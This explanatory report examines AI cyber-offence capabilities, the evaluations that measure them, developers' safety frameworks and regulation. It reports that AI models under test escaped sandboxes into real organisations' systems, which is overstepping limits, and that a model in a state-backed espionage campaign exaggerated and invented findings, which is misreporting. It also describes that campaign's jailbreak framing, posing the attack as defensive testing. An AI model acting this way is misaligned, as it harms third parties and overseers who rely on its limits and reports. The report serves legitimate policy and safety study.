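# Could AI companies with weak safety commitments enable large-scale cyber attacks, and how are lawmakers responding?

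## What is the concern, and which companies does it cover?

The most capable AI models can find flaws in software and work out how to use them to break into computers. The companies that build these models largely decide who may use them and within what limits. Software runs banks, medical records and power grids, and much of it contains undiscovered flaws, so one company's careless decision could harm people who never dealt with that company.

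This arrangement drew wide attention in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws and said it would not release the model to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to parties with no commitment to using them safely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published later that month, asked what would happen if the next such model came from a company whose leaders saw the same abilities and chose a fast, wide release, or published the model for anyone to download. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly warned that Anthropic's restraint was responsible but voluntary, and that little would compel the next company to copy it.

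### How a flaw becomes a break-in

Suppose a clinic lets patients look up their test results online, but the programmer forgot to make one page check that the person asking for a record is the patient. Anyone who uses that page can get the record. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. An *exploit* is a working method of using such a flaw to get into or control a system. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix.

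Serious break-ins often take more than one flaw. The first might let an attacker in as an ordinary user, and another might give that user an administrator's powers. Anthropic reported that its withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview, combined several flaws in this way to take complete control of a machine running Linux, the system used by most of the world's servers. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The flaws in both systems have been fixed. Such flaws can survive for decades because few people have the skill to find them, but AI models are making that skill less scarce.

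Mythos Preview is a *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A model's *developer* is the company that trains it and decides how to test, secure and release it. A model consists of *weights*, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights, which makes the model an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, and the developer cannot undo the release.

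The difference matters because it affects *safeguards*, the measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, monitoring, customer checks and restricted access. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for attackers and cut them off, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. The risk grows when people set a model up as an *AI agent*, which uses tools such as a command line to carry out many steps with little human help.

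### Three routes from a developer to an attack

"An AI company enables a cyberattack" can describe three quite different events.

In a *deliberate attack*, the developer uses its own model to break into other people's systems, for profit or on behalf of a government. Safety rules written for AI companies barely address this case. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to protect their models against insider threats, which are defined to include hostile operations by senior management. But the listed precautions, such as background checks on employees, protect a company from rogue insiders and are of little use when its leaders want the attack.

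*Permissive release* means that a developer makes a model too easy to get and someone else uses it to attack. The developer may publish the weights, sell access with few safeguards, or secure the model so poorly that outsiders get in. Just Security gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which published a model's weights in January 2025, as an example of open release. Cautious companies can also fail to secure their models. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, days after the model's limited release. Capabilities can also spread in ways that no single developer controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to published research and to unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's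 answers.

In *careless testing*, a developer is measuring what its model can do, and the model breaks into a real system outside the test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had escaped a sealed environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations from a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet by mistake. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards on purpose. Anthropic wrote that its models had run without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. Testers reduce or remove such protections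 to see what a model can do without them, which leaves the isolation of the test environment as the main protection.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs such tests on advanced models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at AISI in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of a cybersecurity firm, expects more incidents like these.

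Each kind of event would need a different safeguard. A safety policy will not stop a developer that intends to attack, so deliberate attacks are a matter for criminal law and for states. The risk from permissive release depends on who gets access and how well the developer guards the weights. Careless testing is largely an engineering problem, because someone has to check that the test environment is sealed and read the logs.

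### What counts as large-scale

In this report, a large-scale attack is one that hits many victims at once or disrupts critical infrastructure, meaning services a society cannot go long without, such as electricity, hospitals and payments. Lawmakers have used similar definitions. Signatories of the EU chapter must assess the risk of "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a numerical threshold, which is 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Just Security.

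The billion-dollar threshold is useful only for damage that comes from a single event or a single model. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while noting that it is hard to estimate. At that rate, ordinary cybercrime does a billion dollars of damage in less than a day.

AI could cause damage on that scale because every machine running the same version of a program has the same flaws. An exploit that works on one machine will often work on the others, and AI agents can try it against thousands of targets without anyone hiring thousands of attackers. A model's contribution should be measured by its *uplift*, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with the other means available. A skilled state hacking team may gain little from a model that greatly expands what a novice can do. The EU chapter covers both lower barriers for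 newcomers and greater impact for any attacker.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July affected a handful of organisations. They are evidence that models can get into real systems without being asked to, but the harm was far from large-scale.

### What a strong commitment consists of

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. In AI safety the main one is the *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight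 give conditions for halting development.

A strong commitment has some machinery behind the document, and the EU chapter gives a fair idea of what that involves:

- *Outside testing.* The evaluators should have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. They also need time, and the chapter treats 20 business days as enough for most risks. Government bodies do some of this work: AISI in the UK, and in the US the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.
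- *Security of weights.* The developer keeps a register of every stored copy, encrypts the copies and limits who can reach them. A thief who takes the weights of a closed model can do with it whatever a downloader can do with an open one.
- *Incident reporting.* The developer tells the authorities within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

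Somebody must also have the power to stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three companies. OpenAI is one of them, and its board can reverse a decision, but its leadership can also decide without involving the internal group that advises it on safety. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, which makes it hard to tell later whether the company kept its word.

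Some of these promises are now legally enforceable. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. Such state laws may not last, because the White House favours *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. Representative Lori Trahan argued in July 2026 that the country "can't run AI safety on the honor system", CFO Dive reported.

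### Why a commitment is different from a culture

A company can write an excellent framework and ignore it. *Safety culture* means the shared habits and incentives that lead an organisation to act on risks even when that means losing time or money. The EU chapter lists signs of it, most of which an outsider would struggle to see: staff can challenge decisions about risk and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, managers act on internal reports, and nobody punishes an employee who goes to the authorities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) borrows a scale from safety engineering that runs from "pathological" organisations, which deny problems and blame people for them, to "generative" ones, which look for hidden faults before they cause an accident. It recommends that auditors place AI companies on that scale as well as check that the policies exist.

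A company's safety practices can be weaker or stronger than its published framework suggests. Elon Musk's company xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Other companies may take more care than they admit in public, partly because a detailed promise creates legal exposure. SaferAI's scores for risk culture are also based on what the frameworks say, not on how staff behave. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less because their frameworks hardly mention the subject.

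Behaviour after an accident is better evidence, though it can be hard to interpret. After OpenAI disclosed its break-ins, Anthropic looked for any of its own, halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and published what it found. That looks like a healthy culture. But the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth, from January, that the company discovered only in August.

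### Which companies the concern covers

Policymakers and commentators have had different companies in mind. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) proposed that developers notify the government before frontier releases, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said such rules could constrain "less responsible companies". After the July disclosures, Rep. Casar's office wrote to the Speaker of the House to ask for hearings. That letter was about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose frameworks scored highest in SaferAI's study.

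Both concerns are reasonable, because developers do not divide neatly into responsible and reckless ones. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company looks weak against their criteria, which are deliberately demanding and come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company can do well in one area and badly in another. xAI had the lowest score of the twelve for its planned safeguards (5%) but one of the better ones for protecting staff who speak up (75%, against 25% for OpenAI). Rankings also depend on the assessor. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

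Some developers have published no safety framework, which is the clearest case of weak commitments and leaves outsiders with very little information. SaferAI lists six companies that promised a framework but had not produced one, and names Alibaba and DeepSeek as having neither promised nor published one. These companies' models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's test models were inside Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's response team first turned to an AI model whose guardrails hindered its work. According to Fortune (2026), the company finished the work with an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that is among SaferAI's six under its old name, Zhipu AI.

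## How much easier do AI models make it to break into computer systems?

A developer's bad decision helps attackers only to the extent that its model gives them something they did not already have. Testers estimate this added help, called uplift, in four ways: they give models hacking puzzles, have them attack simulated company networks, have them search real software for unknown flaws, or compare people who have a model with people who do not. Only the last method measures uplift directly. AISI and the AI companies rely mainly on the other three, which are easier to repeat for each new model.

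### Hacking puzzles

Security specialists train on "capture the flag" puzzles. Each is a small system with a weakness and some hidden text, the flag, that only someone who has broken in can read. AISI has 95 such narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, or figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code.

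Before April 2025 no model could complete a task in the expert tier. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On 30 April 2026 AISI published a comparison, cited in Riegler, Schwall and colleagues' *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), that put Mythos Preview at 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. The two models' scores differ by less than AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, so the ranking means little. More importantly, a second developer had reached the same level within weeks.

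AISI thinks this was no coincidence. The news site The Decoder reported in its account of the GPT-5.5 tests that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision. If so, even a developer that has never thought about computer security and has no plan for misuse will end up with models that can hack as it improves those general skills.

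AISI also uses the puzzles to measure how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

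These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and for most of the suite AISI relies on experts' guesses of how long a task takes instead of timing people doing it. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. Even under that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so they are too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

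Puzzles have a more basic weakness as evidence about real attacks, because each one tests a skill in isolation, on a target designed to have a solution.

### Simulated company networks

A real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who gets stuck on one step may never reach the next. To test whether a model can complete such a sequence by itself, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to controlling it completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

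AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to the April results that Riegler and colleagues cite. By May, AISI had reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new product launch. A developer that tests a model only once, before release, may therefore be testing a weaker model than the one customers later use.

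Performance also depends on how much computing power a model can use during the attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind these two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each tenfold increase in computing power let models complete roughly the same number of extra steps, and the researchers saw no point at which these gains stopped. A model may therefore fail such a test partly because the tester limited its computing power.

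Both networks were easy targets. The models started with network access, a route to the goal existed, and nobody was on duty to notice them. AISI acknowledges that the networks lacked defensive tools and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, and it could not say how the model would do against good defences.

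AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which it expected to last for some time. The network imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it contains no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

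AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is the best available guide to what the most advanced models can do. The two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The five hours and $50 in many headlines describe the single best run.) Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

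The NCSC called the result "a major step change" in offensive capability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several qualifications. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Although they had no passwords, they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer obstacles but also fewer ways in.

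The most important gap is that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair as a description of technical skill. But the results do not establish a minimum for what models could achieve against a live company, where staff can disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password.

### Searches in real software

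Some testers have models attack products that people use instead of simulated targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive security skills, worked with OpenAI on one such evaluation, which gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge had a goal that the testers could verify, and none had a planted flaw. The model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

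During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including flaws in a widely used database system, a common web browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. The testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, a layer of isolation that a real attacker would also have to get past for a full break-in.

This kind of test comes closest to what an attacker wants to do, but its scores are harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance how many of the challenges can be solved. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra did better on those rated hard (39%) than on those rated medium (30%), so human expectations are a poor guide to what a model will struggle with. The model solved none of the challenges in the top category, "Elite". Irregular did this work with the company whose product it was judging, so the percentages should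 be treated with some caution. The zero-days are stronger evidence because the makers of the affected products can check them.

Irregular also tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, which AISI's networks do not test. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above its predecessor's 51%. In the same evaluation, the average success rate on long attack scenarios more than doubled between the two models, from 27% to 59%.

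OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, by which it means that a suitably equipped model can discover zero-days in many well-protected systems and devise new exploits for them without step-by-step human direction. AISI said its results supported the rating. Irregular, however, reported that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's rating and Irregular's finding are consistent only if "well-protected" means something less than "fully hardened", and most organisations' systems fall short of both standards.

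### Trials with people

To measure uplift directly, researchers would recruit people of similar skill, give them all the same target and let half of them use the model. The other half would get everything else an attacker can easily obtain, such as search engines, ordinary hacking tools and older models. The uplift would be the difference between the two groups in how many people broke in and how quickly.

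Volunteers in such a trial may have only an afternoon, while a criminal group has months, and a better model may be out by the time the researchers publish. The answer also depends on whether the researchers recruit beginners or experts. The results from AISI and Irregular do not show which group gains more, because they compare models with other models.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates methods of getting round a model's refusals from 0 to 4, based on how much they help an attacker beyond the available alternatives. As Riegler and colleagues describe it, a method scores zero if a publicly available tool would produce an equivalent result in reasonable time and without extra expert help, however alarming the model's answer looks.

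Automated scoring can greatly overstate how often models help attackers. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 attack prompts to each of two older models, asking for things such as phishing emails and help with hacking. An AI judge scored 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but when one of the researchers read those answers, none contained anything harmful that a person could act on. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 60.9% to 45.8% after the same check. The exact rates are uncertain because only one person checked the answers and did not log each decision, but three automated graders using a stricter published rubric also found that GPT-4o did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

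### What attackers have done with the models

Until 2025, attackers were known to use language models mostly for help with tasks such as improving phishing messages, translating text and writing malicious software faster. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that went beyond this kind of help. It had detected the campaign that September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

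The operators had built software around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included finding and exploiting flaws, collecting passwords, moving between machines and sorting the stolen data. Humans stepped in at a few decision points. The group targeted about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and broke into a small number of them.

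People who have studied the case disagree about how much it proves. Independent analysts pointed out that the tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the campaign was new in its coordination and volume. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work. Its share of the labour therefore doesn't show how much of the difficult work it did. The estimate that it did 80 to 90% of the work also comes from Anthropic, which makes the model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn more generally that AI developers, who need enormous amounts of capital, mix their product news with frightening announcements about what their models can do. They still treat the campaign as real and as different in kind from earlier ones.

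The low success rate offers limited reassurance, because attackers can afford to fail often. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated company attack at about £65.

For most of 2026, AI had much less visible effect on real attacks than the test results suggested it could. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in late September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Then on 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors were reporting intruders who used ready-made packages that turn a model into an attack agent. Security professionals originally wrote such packages for authorised testing.

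One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC attributed the rise to the wide availability of these packages together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to companies' hosted models. Open models and resold access are both forms of permissive release, the first through published weights and the second through poor control over customers.

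The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. The agency gave no figure for the rise, and some of it may reflect existing attackers switching tools rather than additional attacks. It also did not describe any disruption of critical infrastructure. Its account matches the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which judged AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient.

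### Does the ability lie in the model or in the software around it?

The spread of attack packages is relevant to a dispute about what governments should try to control. A model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs software, often called a *harness* or *scaffold*, that gives it tools and instructions, tracks its progress and checks its results. Riegler and colleagues argue that this software matters so much that limiting access to a model is necessary but not enough.

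The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws. They then combined a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, that runs on an ordinary laptop with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of test inputs and a tool that detects when a program mishandles memory. This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts and left the rest to the model, it triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

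The experiment establishes that a model can get credit for work it did not do when it and its harness are scored together. In the complete system, conventional tools did nearly all the work, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The researchers had also refined the system over five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. They concede both points. They also never tried a larger model, and they say they cannot claim that the system matters more than the model.

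AgentFlow, another project they cite, supports their claim better. The same model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. The project also used an open-weight model and an automated search for better harnesses to find ten zero-days in a widely used browser, whose maker confirmed all ten. That took 192 specialised processors running for a week, well beyond the means of a casual criminal.

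Other results point the opposite way. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its successors succeeded in every attempt they completed. Thesis9 notes that AISI acknowledges Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, which partly supports Riegler and colleagues. But the Astra models also built and repaired tools for themselves during the test, which a human would otherwise do when preparing a harness. So as models improve, they start to produce some of the surrounding software themselves.

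Another objection is that restricting models would still stop most people, because a good harness takes months of skilled work and the average attacker has very little without a frontier model. Riegler and colleagues answer that policy is mainly concerned with states and organised criminals, who already have the expertise, and that a harness becomes available to everyone once someone publishes it. The NCSC's report on Artex and similar packages supports the second point. It also strengthens the case for guarding models, because a company can still withhold its model when the harness is free to download.

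### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

AI models that help attackers find flaws in software also help its owners find them first. AISI tried several frontier models on its own systems, and each found problems worth fixing. The effect is visible across the industry. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports NCSC chief executive Richard Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in the autumn of 2026. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in one update.

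The best-known case so far involves PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

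That was a good outcome for defenders, at least in the first five days, but the timing was close, and it was people with good intentions who ran the audits first. If a criminal group had run the same audits before them, there would have been no fix to install when the attacks began.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Martin reports that, according to Chismon, defenders cannot yet use AI as freely because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses very little if an agent crashes somebody else's server, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its own network could shut down a ward. After a flaw is found, someone also has to write the repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and many organisations are slow at installing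 it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Defenders have some advantages. Basic security practices would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen, including those that used AI agents. These agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Irregular's flat scores for evasion suggest that the newest models had not yet changed this, but the NCSC warns that this advantage may not last if developers of attack packages start designing for stealth. Software owners gain most from a new model when they can use it to find and fix their flaws before attackers get one as good.

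## How much time does one company's restraint buy?

Anthropic tried to give software owners that kind of head start in April 2026, when it let only selected defenders use Claude Mythos Preview. A rival's model reached the same level within weeks, and a model that anyone could download did so several months later.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restricted release, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days in the preceding weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the OpenBSD and Linux flaws, it cited a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video encoding and decoding program built into much other software. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

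Anthropic withheld the model for two reasons. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on a less risky Claude Opus model. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and it wanted defenders to find and fix as many vulnerabilities as they could before then. Its stated goal was to let customers use "Mythos-class models" widely once the safeguards worked.

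Eleven outside partners got access at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic extended it to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, promised up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. This was a sensible way to spread the benefit, because a fix in Linux or a major browser protects a huge number of people. Organisations outside the group, such as a hospital with its own custom software, had to wait.

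It is harder to say how much the partners repaired. Anthropic said in April that the software's makers had fixed the three flaws it described. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post from Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by late September, but that figure doesn't show how many were fixed.

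Models of the same class reached the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. The exact date comes from mythos.one, an unofficial site, but AISI also dates the release of Mythos 5 to June. Anthropic released two versions. Fable 5 redirects high-risk requests to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some domains for trusted partners. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into it.

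### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had overstated the model's importance. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, which often cost more and were harder to get. Aisle, a security firm that uses AI, claimed that its own agents had outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing service, so its claim warrants the same caution as Anthropic's.

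Others accepted the company's reasoning. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) was written on the day of the announcement, when Willison, a software developer, had little to go on except what Anthropic had published. AISI later provided better evidence when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete its simulated attack on a corporate network. That result answers part of the objection about bugs that people could already find, since completing an attack takes much more than finding a flaw.

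Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski's warning that AI developers mix product news with frightening announcements fits Anthropic's announcement fairly well. In the same post that described the danger, the company advertised the model's record scores in programming, listed the price participants would pay after their free credits ran out, and argued that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. None of this makes the danger less real, and nine weeks without general sales presumably cost the company money. But if restraint is also good publicity, a company might drop it once the publicity is no longer worth the lost sales.

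### How soon rivals followed

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published results that put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about the same level as Mythos Preview. Training a frontier model takes far longer than three weeks, so OpenAI must have been far into developing GPT-5.5 before the announcement. Anthropic's decision did not slow its competitors, and the company had no means of slowing them.

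Other developers soon caught up. By June OpenAI had made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and Axios reported that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulated attack.

For 23 days, therefore, Anthropic alone could decide who had access to this level of ability. After that, access also depended on the choices of OpenAI, and then of every other company that caught up. Defenders still had an advantage as long as all of these companies hosted their own models and screened their customers, but it would shrink sharply once a developer published the weights of a comparable model.

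### How testers measure the open-weight lag

To estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, testers give an open model and several closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the most similar score, and compare release dates. AISI published its first such estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, in February.

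On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI combined the two results into a range of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. It is also unclear, when a model gets stuck halfway through, whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or had lost track of a long plan.

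In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch combines many cybersecurity tests into one index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That placed it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165.

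Epoch and AISI measure the lag from different dates. Epoch counted back from October, the month of its estimate, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. Epoch's scores would give a lag of between four and five months by that method, so the two groups agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. The lag in hacking is also close to the lag in general ability, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May at an average of four months.

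### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

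On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 might trail on exploits because of distillation from US models. The institutes assessing it could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. TechInformed reports that Moonshot went ahead and published the weights under a custom licence.

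### April plus six or seven months

If open-weight models are six to seven months behind, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos Preview should have appeared in October or November 2026, counting from April. AISI's range of four to seven months gives a wider window, from August to November. The models that came out in that period fit both estimates quite well.

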